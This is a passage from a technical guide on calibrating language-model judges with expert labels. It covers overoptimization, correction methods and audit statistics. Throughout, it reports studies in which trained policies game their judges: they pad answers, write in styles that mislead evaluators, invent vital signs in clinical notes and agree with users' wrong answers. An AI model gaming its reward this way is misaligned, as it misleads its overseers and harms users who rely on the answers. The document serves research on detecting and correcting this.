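| Best of 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Best of 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Best of 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 |

The change can never exceed 2, so the bound barely limits it for best-of-16 and doesn't limit it at all once the divergence reaches 2 nats. Using TV directly lowers the limit for best-of-16 only to 1.56. Guaranteeing a change of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale requires a KL of 0.0002, which would leave the policy nearly untouched.

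The bound uses the divergence over whole answers. If a training log shows 0.005 nats per token (a token is a word or word fragment), a 300-token answer has a divergence of 1.5 nats, and the bound allows a change of up to 1.73. The bound also assumes that the questions, the judge and the experts' standard have stayed the same.

The bound can show that a tiny update is safe, but a large divergence doesn't prove that the calibration is wrong. A chatbot that learned to open every answer with a new greeting would have a large divergence from its previous version, perhaps with no effect on the judge's errors.

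### Overoptimization of reward models

Before language models became common judges, developers mostly trained *reward models*, which learn from human comparisons to give each answer a single score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimizing a policy against such a score. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers ranked by the larger model. They then optimized a policy against each small model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely through repeated small updates.

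As optimization continued, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the large model's score well:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the early benefit of optimization, and β describes how quickly the small model's errors undo it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before quality fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

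One of their questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small reward model chose among 10 answers, it picked "A sponge". Among 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored almost four times as high and the large model scored below zero. (Single questions are erratic. With 30,000 answers, the winner was about a pothole, and the large model scored it slightly above the sponge.)

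The regression from the first example can't explain these results. Gao and colleagues derived the same formula and noted that if quality and error were independent and normally distributed, quality would always rise with the score. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so the KL at which quality peaks for one method doesn't predict where it peaks for the other. Their curves are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from GPT-3 models and another model was used in place of the expert. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the evaluator and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate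 reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the location of the peak must also depend on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on.

### Training against a language-model judge

More recent studies use language models as judges during training. Few collect expert labels, so most compare the training judge with an answer key or with stronger judges.

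Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used an answer key. He trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a fixed judge that was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Every few steps, he tested the policy on the same 200 held-out problems. The table shows results for three of the judges, all from the Qwen2.5 family. The last column gives the difference estimate after 150 steps, calculated with the mean residual from before training.

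| Policy | Judge | Judge accepts (start → end) | Correct (start → end) | Corrected with old residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 44% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 67% |
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 65% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 73% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 82% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 82% |

The old correction would have shown an improvement in all six cases, although accuracy rose in none, and its error ranges from 11 to 56 points. The regression would have failed too, because the share of accepted answers that were correct changed during training. The weakest judge was better than chance on the smaller policy's original answers, so at least 33 percent of the answers it accepted must have been correct. By the end of training it accepted nearly every answer, and 9 percent were correct.

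Sensitivity and specificity were no more stable. Wang set a threshold at which the 3B judge accepted 80 percent of the smaller policy's correct answers before training. At that threshold, the judge accepted 27 percent of wrong answers before training and 86 percent late in training. By the time this false-positive rate had risen 30 percent of the way to its maximum, the policy already had a KL divergence of 5 to 7 nats from the original policy, far beyond the range where the KL bound is useful.

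In a control experiment that used the answer key as the reward, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points on 500 problems, which suggests that the judge caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge may reflect the short training recipe. The experiments used small models and easy problems, with two to four runs for each combination. Within a model family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of training, but judges of about the same size from different families varied widely in how many they accepted.

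*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found a similar pattern with a larger policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model trained on mathematics with the weaker Flash Lite as its judge. The policy quickly learned to exploit the judge, but the judge remained useful throughout training when a second model criticised the policy's answers before the judge decided.

### When answers have no key

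For medical advice or scientific explanations, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that it checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training iterations, a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. With the weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

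Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, compared scores from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, with scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, every 20 steps. On medical questions from outside the training data, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent. It then declined while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points, so if the stronger judge is right, a correction estimated at the start of training would leave about 15 points of error. Had the gap been constant, a calibration from any stage of training would have removed it.

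A stronger judge may also be misled. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Policies trained with judges that scored without reasoning first showed the familiar divergence between the training judge's scores and the gold standard's. Policies trained with judges that reasoned first scored very well with the gold-standard judge, but largely because they had learned a style of output that misled it too. Outputs in this style also did well on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of small judge had agreed with the gold standard about equally well on ordinary test answers, so a static test gave little warning that the resulting policies would differ.

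Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three frontier models to compare the trained policy with the original. The models preferred the trained policy on 86 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78 percent without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

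*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used a single evaluator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with two sets of medical criteria. Training raised a Qwen3-4B model's score on criteria of the kind used as the reward from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat run, most of the fall came within the first 50 steps. Adding up points for separate criteria seems to have been a major cause, because the model could make up for missing the key decision by mentioning easier things. When the researchers scored the same criteria in groups or as a whole, the final score was about 35 to 37.

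If experts grade with the same rubric as the judge, their labels can correct the judge's mistakes in applying it, but the corrected score will still measure only what the rubric covers. A company that wants to know whether patients get good advice must ask its experts whether the advice is good.

### Cases where people agreed with the judge

Training against a judge can improve a model. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The judge, but not the policy, had access to rubrics drawn from published papers. In a 225-hour study, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70 percent of research goals. Panels of frontier models that graded plans for medical papers and recent preprints also found improvements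 of 12 to 22 percent.

Other studies with human raters point the same way:

- *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that the majority of human raters preferred the trained policy in 50.7 percent of comparisons and the original in 8.7 percent. For a majority of four model judges, the figures were 63.3 and 13.3 percent. The raters were not experts.
- *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) took 200 comparisons from checkpoints throughout a training run. Two of the authors preferred the policy's answer in 70.0 and 71.5 percent of them, and GPT-5-nano did so in 68.5 percent. Pooling the checkpoints could hide a growing gap, and GPT-5-nano served only as an evaluator, so the policy had not been optimized against it.
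- In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026), a trained practitioner agreed with the training judge on 62 of 80 pairs of coaching replies from four rounds of training. That is too few to measure a change from one round to the next.

Evidence from other judges is weaker, but some of it is also positive. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that adding an expert-guided rubric to the reward also raised scores from two judges that didn't use the rubric, by about one point out of 100. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the training that harmed medical answers improved writing by 16 points on the held-out measure.

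It isn't clear what separates the good cases from the bad ones. Goel and colleagues strictly limited the length of the final plans, which may have removed one easy way to gain points. But in the medical experiment, cutting answers by 42 percent restored almost none of the lost quality. The published cases also can't show how common divergence is, since researchers who study reward hacking look for settings where it occurs, and those who propose a training method have reason to report success. Even the good cases don't justify keeping an old calibration, because a preference for the new model shows that it improved, but the judge may still exaggerate the size of the improvement.

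### Choosing prompts and checkpoints by judge score

A team that never trains on judge scores may still use them to choose between versions of its chatbot. Suppose the company tries ten system prompts and keeps the one with the highest average score. The chatbot's true accuracy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, and so does the judge's average error. If both are normal and independent, the winner appears 4.4 points better than the average prompt but is only 2.2 points better. Scoring more answers per prompt wouldn't help, because the judge's preference for one prompt's style doesn't average out. (Tuning the judge's own prompt on calibration labels is a different problem, covered under drawing the expert sample.)

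An automated search optimizes more strongly against the judge, since it can try hundreds of prompts and build each on the last. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes production systems in which such a search raised the judge's score without improving performance on the task. The paper recommends adding fixed checks that don't depend on a judge.

Choosing a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, is even riskier because the judge's error tends to grow as training continues. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge gave its highest score at the last checkpoint or the one before it. With the weak judge, the panel's score had peaked earlier and was already falling. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

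In the science run by Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. They ran that judge only at checkpoints because it cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric provided, then measure how much less likely those answers are under the same model when the rubric is removed. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The gap can help a team decide when to stop training, but it doesn't provide a quality score.

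### Label the final policy's outputs

To evaluate the model correctly, the company can finish all selection and training, then have experts label a random sample of the final policy's outputs. The policy here means the whole system that users will use, so if the company sends users the best of 16 answers, the experts must label winning answers, not random ones from the 16. In the first example, the mean residual on the new labels would be −1.25, and the difference estimator would return 2.50 − 1.25 = 1.25.

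With these labels, the company can keep using the judge it optimized against, because the correction doesn't require an accurate judge. Switching to a different judge for the final evaluation is optional, and without new labels it offers no guarantee, because the new judge may share the first one's errors.

The optimized judge will save fewer labels, though. In the best-of-16 example, the squared correlation between scores and labels falls from 0.50 among ordinary answers to about 0.23 among the winners, so the judge saves less than half as many labels as before. After training, it may save almost none. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that late in one run, all eight answers received full rubric credit on 41.2 percent of questions. The company should therefore plan its sample as if it had no judge, which for 200 pass/fail labels means an interval of up to about ±7 points. If another judge still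 distinguishes good answers from bad ones, using its scores instead would narrow the interval.

New labels are valid only for the policy that produced the outputs. If the company uses them to choose between two final candidates, it needs a separate set to report the winner's score, to avoid the winner's curse. If it resumes training after seeing the result, it has to label a new sample of outputs when training ends. Labels collected during training are for keeping the reward accurate, and the section on training covers when to collect them.

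## Training with corrected judge scores

A company that trains its chatbot on judge scores can use expert labels during the run both to report how good the current policy is on average and to change what the policy learns. The difference estimator works for reporting, as long as the labels come from the current policy. It can't change what the policy learns, because it subtracts the same amount, the judge's average error, from every score.

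### Why a constant correction has no effect

Reinforcement learning moves the policy's parameters in the direction that increases its expected reward. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the standard formula for this direction:

gradient = average of R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's own answers

R is the reward for answer y to question x, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives this answer, and ∇ log π is the change in parameters that makes the answer more likely.

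Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the expected policy gradient. The added term is c times the average of ∇ log π over the policy's answers. This average weights each answer by its probability π, and π × ∇ log π = ∇π, so it equals the gradient of the sum of all the answers' probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The same holds if the constant differs between questions.

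Engineers subtract such constants on purpose to make the updates less noisy. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, explain that many methods subtract the mean reward of all the answers to the same question. One of these is GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. It generates a group of answers to each question and, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sets out, replaces each reward with an advantage:

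advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

Any offset that all the answers in a group share disappears from this formula exactly, not just on average. Here are four invented answers to one question, with the judge's scores corrected by the mean residual of −0.15:

| Answer | Expert label | Judge score | Corrected score | Corrected score minus group mean | Expert label minus group mean |
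|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.40 |
| Correct but terse | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Wrong, padded with links | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.30 |

The corrected scores average 0.50, the same as the expert labels, so they would give the correct average quality. Training on them would still make the padded wrong answer more likely and the terse correct one less likely, as training on the uncorrected scores would. In general, the error the judge introduces into the gradient is the covariance between S − Y and ∇ log π, which doesn't depend on the mean residual.

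Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. Applying Rogan–Gladen to each reward subtracts one constant and divides by another, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) points out that GRPO's centring and standardisation can cancel any such change. With a yes/no judge, any correction based only on the verdict has this form, because it assigns one number to passes and another to fails. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, such a correction changes the size of the update but not its direction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates one pair of error rates from a small calibration set. It leaves to future work the case where the rates vary by question or change during training.

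For some judges, no correction is necessary. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that if a judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, GRPO-style training moves towards correct answers whenever Youden's index is positive, and a worse judge only slows it down. If the index is negative, as it is for a judge that reverses every expert verdict, training moves towards wrong answers, even though such a judge can still yield an unbiased average.

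A positive index does not give this protection when the judge's error rate depends on the type of answer. Suppose the judge passes 90 percent of correct answers, 30 percent of ordinary wrong ones, and every wrong answer that cites an invented help page. If the policy rarely cites such pages, the index is about 0.6. But wrong answers that cite them have the highest expected reward, so sufficiently strong optimization will lead the policy to produce them.

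*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. So experts who only say which of two answers is better can correct the training, but unlike a mean residual, they can't show whether the judge's average score is too high.

### Corrections that differ between answers

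The simplest useful correction is a learned map, a regression that predicts the expert label from the judge score and other features of the answer. Suppose the company's labels give

predicted label = 0.10 + 0.8 × S − 0.05 × length in hundreds of words

A 150-word answer with a judge score of 0.80 gets a reward of about 0.67, and a 600-word answer with a score of 0.90 gets 0.52. The map reverses their order, so it changes what the policy learns. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trains language models on a judge's probabilities after debiasing them and calibrating them to labels. It lists earlier work that used such probabilities as rewards and reports that none of that work measured calibration on the policy's own answers during training.

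The same paper argues that a reward's accuracy on a benchmark poorly predicts how well training will go, and that the proper test is to train with the reward. The paper compares the result with training on an answer key and training on random rewards. The random control is necessary because some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are random.

A team can also refit a whole reward model on new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why more labels on the starting policy's answers may not be enough. If the reward model is too simple to reproduce the experts' judgment exactly, its best fit depends on which answers the experts labelled. Even with unlimited labels, a model that fits the starting policy's answers as well as possible can score the trained policy's answers incorrectly.

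Some methods update the reward without asking experts. *Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and the reward model together, using rule-based checks that are rarely wrong when they mark an answer correct. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a second language model reads the answers that training is reinforcing, looks for recurring tricks, and writes a penalty for each. The system drops a penalty once the policy stops triggering it. These methods can respond much faster than experts, but rules exist only for some tasks, and a language model may miss the same faults that the reward model misses.

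### A corrected training loss

Another way to use the labels is to correct the loss, the quantity that training minimises. This idea comes from self-training, in which one model's predictions, called pseudo-labels, stand in for missing labels when training another. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, proposed the following loss:

corrected loss = mean pseudo-label loss on all data − mean pseudo-label loss on labelled data + mean expert-label loss on labelled data

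For a squared loss with a single average to estimate, minimising the corrected loss gives the difference estimator. In the first worked example, the judge passed 6,800 of 10,000 answers. Of the 200 answers that experts also labelled, the judge passed 132 and the experts passed 120. The corrected loss gives a pass rate of 62 percent, because it treats the labelled answers as representative of the whole pool. The more obvious approach is to combine the data and replace pseudo-labels with expert labels where they exist. This gives 6,788 passes, or 67.9 percent, so the expert labels have almost no influence.

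The labelled and unlabelled data must come from the same distribution, or the last two terms need density-ratio weights. As with doubly robust methods for missing labels, the weighted loss is right on average if either the weights or the pseudo-labels are accurate.

They also found that minimising the loss directly could make training unstable. One likely reason is that the minus sign leaves the total with no lower limit. If a pseudo-label is wrong, the model can keep making the second term more negative by becoming more certain of the expert's label. To address this, they multiplied the correction by a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 during training.

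On an image-classification task with a fifth of the images labelled, training with the corrected loss gave accuracy 5.5 points higher than simple mixing. The gains were less consistent elsewhere. In object detection for self-driving cars, the corrected loss raised mean average precision, a standard detection score, from 11.6 to 12.3 with a sixteenth of the labels, but lowered it from 28.4 to 27.5 with a quarter.

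Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied the idea to language models. Their method, DDPO, modifies DPO, which trains a policy directly on pairs of answers where one is marked as preferred. DDPO computes the DPO loss with the judge's preferences on all pairs, then subtracts the average difference between the judge-based and expert-based losses on the labelled pairs. If the labelled answers came from another model, each pair's weight is the product of its two answers' density ratios. If both ratios are 4, the pair's weight is 16, so a mismatch between models reduces precision more here than when estimating a mean.

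They tested DDPO on positive film reviews written by a small model with 125 million parameters. They flipped 40 percent of the preferences at random to imitate a bad judge, then restored the true preference for a fifth of the pairs. The trained policies beat the starting policy this often, according to a sentiment classifier:

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Mixed labels, ordinary DPO | 83.9% |
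| Mixed labels, DDPO | 93.3% |
| True labels for every pair, ordinary DPO | 96.1% |

The improvement is large, but random flips are the easiest kind of error to correct. They slow learning without favouring any kind of answer, so the policy has no bias to exploit. A real judge that overrates padded answers would be a harder test. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the "true" preferences in this experiment.

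Related methods are designed to keep the correction valid as the policy changes. Xia and colleagues' second method, DIPO, reweights the same expert labels at every step to match the current policy, and limits the size of the weights. It still needs labels on the kinds of answers the current policy produces. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) develops a preference method that remains consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct.

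With fresh labels, a company could correct the gradient itself by adding the average of (Y − S) × ∇ log π over a random sample of current answers. The corrected gradient would be unbiased at every update but very noisy. If each update used three labels and 500 judge scores, with standard deviations of 0.4 for the residuals (Y − S) and 0.45 for the scores, the correction would contribute more than ten times as much noise as the judge's scores.

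### The correction becomes the new target

With any correction, the policy optimizes the corrected score, so training selects for the remaining errors. The length penalty above removes the advantage of long answers, but if the judge also overrates a confident tone, training will favor short, confident answers. The labels might not have shown this bias, because few of the original answers were both confident and wrong.

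Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, derived a limit on the damage. They assume that training makes an answer with reward r more common by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where β is the strength of optimization. Compared with training on the expert labels themselves, the loss of quality (after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model) is then at most

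(β / 2) × C × variance of the correction's remaining errors

The variance is taken over the distribution the labelled answers came from. The coverage factor, C, is the largest factor by which training could make any answer more common than it was in that distribution. A constant error has no variance, so it does no harm here either. But a correction that fits its labels almost perfectly can still fail if C is huge, which happens when training favours answers that the experts almost never saw.

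The remedy is to label the answers that training is likely to produce. In *envelope sampling*, the team first optimizes a copy of the model against the uncorrected judge. The team then samples answers from this copy, giving extra weight to the less likely ones, and has the sampled answers labelled. The method assumes that the true and corrected rewards are both close to the judge's reward, which a team usually can't check.

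Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on clinical notes written by Qwen3-4B from transcripts of doctor's appointments. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. A stronger model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes, and the policy then trained on the new scores for up to 128 updates. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the labels in place of physicians.

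| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling original model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

About 1.6 percent of the original model's notes contained three or more invented signs, so a set of eight would include such a note only about 12 percent of the time. Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but final quality was barely higher than before training.

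A second experiment used questions on which the user had stated a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreeing with it. The model was wrong 3.1 percent of the time before optimization and 37.7 percent after. With 256 labels on the original model's answers, the error rate was still above 33 percent, but 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1 percent. The correction replaced the judge's score with the true one on every labelled answer, so it could not generalise from one question to another. A correction based on a regression or rubric might need fewer labels.

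Because envelope labels are deliberately unrepresentative, a company still needs a separate random sample to report average quality.

Updating the reward doesn't guarantee a fix either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the policy and its evaluator can settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

### How often to refresh the labels

Suppose the company can afford 3,000 expert labels for a run of 1,000 updates. It could buy them all at the start, but the mean residual drifts as the policy changes, so the estimate would become outdated. Spreading the labels over many small rounds would keep the estimates current but make each one noisier.

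Let the residual standard deviation be 0.4 and let the mean residual drift steadily by 0.01 per 100 updates. If the company refreshes its estimate every T updates, it has 3T labels for each refresh. Just before the next one, the estimate has drifted out of date by 0.0001 × T, so

mean squared error = 0.4² / (3T) + (0.0001 × T)²

| Refresh every | Labels each time | Sampling error | Drift before next refresh | Total error |
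|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 updates | 150 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| 100 updates | 300 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 140 updates | 420 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| 200 updates | 600 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 500 updates | 1,500 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 updates | 3,000 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The best interval between labeling rounds is about 140 updates, which means seven rounds of about 430 labels each. Any interval between 100 and 200 updates is almost as good. Buying all the labels at the start would quadruple the final error.

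With residual standard deviation σ, k labels per update and a drift of d per update, the best interval is

T = (σ² / (2 × k × d²))^(1/3)

If the drift is eight times as fast, the company should refresh four times as often, and the smallest achievable error doubles:

| Drift per 100 updates | Best interval | Labels each time | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 139 updates | 416 | 0.024 |
| 0.02 | 87 updates | 262 | 0.030 |
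| 0.05 | 47 updates | 142 | 0.041 |
| 0.10 | 30 updates | 90 | 0.052 |

Real drift can be even faster. In Wang's run with the smaller policy and the 3B judge, the mean residual moved by 0.42 in 150 steps, or 0.28 per 100 steps. At that rate, the formula would give 45 new labels every 15 updates, and the error would still be 7 points.

These intervals minimise the error at its worst point, just before a refresh. Minimising the average squared error over the whole interval gives an interval of 200 updates instead of 140. If experts are available throughout, the company can do better by labelling three answers at every update and averaging the most recent 660 labels. In the original example, this keeps the error at about 0.019 once the run is under way.

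The schedule keeps the reported average accurate, but a correction that differs between answers needs more labels. For example, if half the answers are padded, the company's estimate of how much more the judge overrates padded answers than the others has twice the standard error of the mean residual. At the same drift, the best interval grows to about 220 updates and the error grows to 0.038.

### Fresh labels against fixed ones

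Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how fresh labels affect the policy. They ran four rounds of training on a 410-million-parameter model. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, standing in for human labellers, compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on these comparisons and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

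One version trained each reward model on only the newest comparisons. After the first round, policies that had moved more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from the starting model scored below zero with the 7-billion-parameter model. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive even at high divergence. Each reward model had the same number of labels, so the improvement came from using labels on optimized answers, although the whole process used four times as many labels as the first round.

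Training on all comparisons from every round worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, so old labels are worth keeping when refitting a reward model. An expert's verdict on an old answer is still correct, even though the old answers no longer represent the policy's output. Most methods gained little after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

The researchers got these results by resetting the policy to its starting point before each round. When they instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average score with the large model did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Better labels may not fix a policy that has already learned to exploit the reward.

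This study and the one on envelope sampling both support labelling optimized answers, but they used models in place of experts. Dandapanthula and colleagues also point out the cost of repeated rounds, each of which needs a new batch of labels and another training run.

### When to stop

The judge's score can't show when to stop training, because it may keep rising after quality has peaked. The closest published stopping rule is *EvalStop* (2026), which ends runs when their scores on downstream evaluations indicate overoptimization. In simulations, 98 percent of the runs it flagged were overoptimized, and it wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of healthy runs. It has not yet been tested on real training runs, and it doesn't use expert labels.

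A company that already refreshes its labels can use them to decide when to stop training. At each refresh, experts label a random sample of the current policy's answers to questions outside the training set, and the company computes the corrected average score. It stops training when this average has not reached a new high for two refreshes in a row, then returns to the checkpoint where it was highest.

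With 430 labels per round, each corrected score has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If quality is rising by 3 points per round, the rule has only about a 1 percent chance of triggering at a given refresh. If quality peaks and then falls by 3 points per round, the rule will stop the run two refreshes after the peak about 85 percent of the time. Slower changes are harder to detect, so a company that expects gains of a point per round should wait longer or buy more labels. After repairing the reward, the company should resume from the earlier checkpoint or the original model, not from the policy that triggered the rule, given what Wolf and colleagues found.

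The company can use the same new labels for both the stopping rule and the correction if it first computes the corrected score with the existing judge, which has had no access to those labels, and only then refits the correction on them.

### Keeping a judge and some labels out of training

A second judge not used in the reward can score every checkpoint between refreshes. In runs by Liu and colleagues with 1.7-billion-parameter training judges, every policy eventually earned a very high score from its own judge. When scored by GPT-OSS-120B, which was not used in the reward, the policies trained with non-reasoning judges fell to a very low score, and those trained with reasoning judges reached a higher peak but also declined.

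A separate judge can only warn of a problem, though. If its score falls while the training judge's rises, the company should have experts label some answers at once. If both scores rise, the policy may have improved or may be exploiting a weakness that the judges share, as policies did in the same researchers' runs with larger reasoning judges. The warning also becomes less reliable each time the company uses the separate judge to choose a checkpoint or revise a rubric, since those choices favour policies that this judge overrates.

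For this reason, the company should also reserve some questions and part of its expert budget until all training and selection are over. Of 3,000 labels, it might reserve 400 to mark the final policy's answers, which gives a confidence interval of about ±4 points if the residual standard deviation is still 0.4. Spreading the other 2,600 over the run lengthens the best refresh interval only from 139 to about 145 updates and raises the error by less than a tenth, which is worth accepting for a final score that no earlier decision has influenced.

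## Testing whether an old calibration still holds

Suppose the company corrected its chatbot's March score by subtracting 6 points and now has a September pool from a new version. A *residual audit* uses fresh expert labels to check whether subtracting 6 points still gives the right average.

### The audit, step by step

Let f be the old calibration, the rule that turns a judge score into a predicted expert label. The March correction is f = S − 0.06, but f can also be a regression that uses other features, such as length.

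1. Before any labelling, the company fixes f, the number of labels and what it will do after each result.
2. It draws answers at random from the September pool and scores them with the judge that scores the rest of the pool.
3. Experts label every drawn answer without seeing the judge's scores.
4. For each answer, the company computes the remaining error, Y − f.
5. It tests whether the mean remaining error is zero, using a t-test.
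6. It keeps the old calibration or replaces it, as decided in step 1.

Suppose 200 labels give a mean remaining error of −0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error is 0.4/√200, or 0.028, so the mean is about 2.5 standard errors below zero (p ≈ 0.014). The old correction leaves the September score about 7 points too high.

By the identity from the first section, a score is unbiased exactly when the mean remaining error in the pool is zero. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) bases its evaluation method on this identity. It recommends a separate audit for each policy, and for each time window or user group that a team wants to make a claim about.

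A failed audit means that f is wrong for the new pool, but not necessarily that anything has changed since March, because the March correction had sampling error too. If it came from 200 labels and nothing has changed, an audit with another 200 labels will still fail about 17 percent of the time. To test for a change, the company has to include the uncertainty of both samples. Landesberg and Narayan do this by refitting the calibration several times, leaving out a different part of the old labels each time.

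Labels from the same conversation also may not be independent, and the test should account for this. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 code repositories. Tests that treated the tasks as independent found at least one false difference in 18.8 percent of runs, compared with 3.5 percent for tests that treated each repository as one unit.

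### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan tried the audit on 5,000 opening messages from Chatbot Arena, of which they kept 4,961 with complete data. Five policies answered each message:

- *Base* was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt.
- *Clone* was the same model and prompt with a different random seed.
- *Premium* was the larger Llama 3.1 405B.
- *Parallel universe* was Llama 3.3 70B, told to imagine parallel universes and pick the response that most improved the user's life.
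- *Unhelpful* was instructed to confuse and mislead the user.

GPT-4.1 nano, the judge, scored every answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5 scored the same answers with the same prompt at about 16 times the cost. Its scores, which the paper calls the "oracle", took the place of expert labels.

The calibration used isotonic regression, which fits the non-decreasing curve closest to the labels. If answers with a judge score of 60 have an average label of 0.7 and those with a score of 70 average 0.6, the method pools the two groups and gives both the same prediction. Judges often favour long answers whatever their quality, so the recommended version predicts the label from score and length, ranks the answers by this prediction, and fits the non-decreasing curve to the ranks. In both versions, the predictions have the same average as the labels on the labelled sample.

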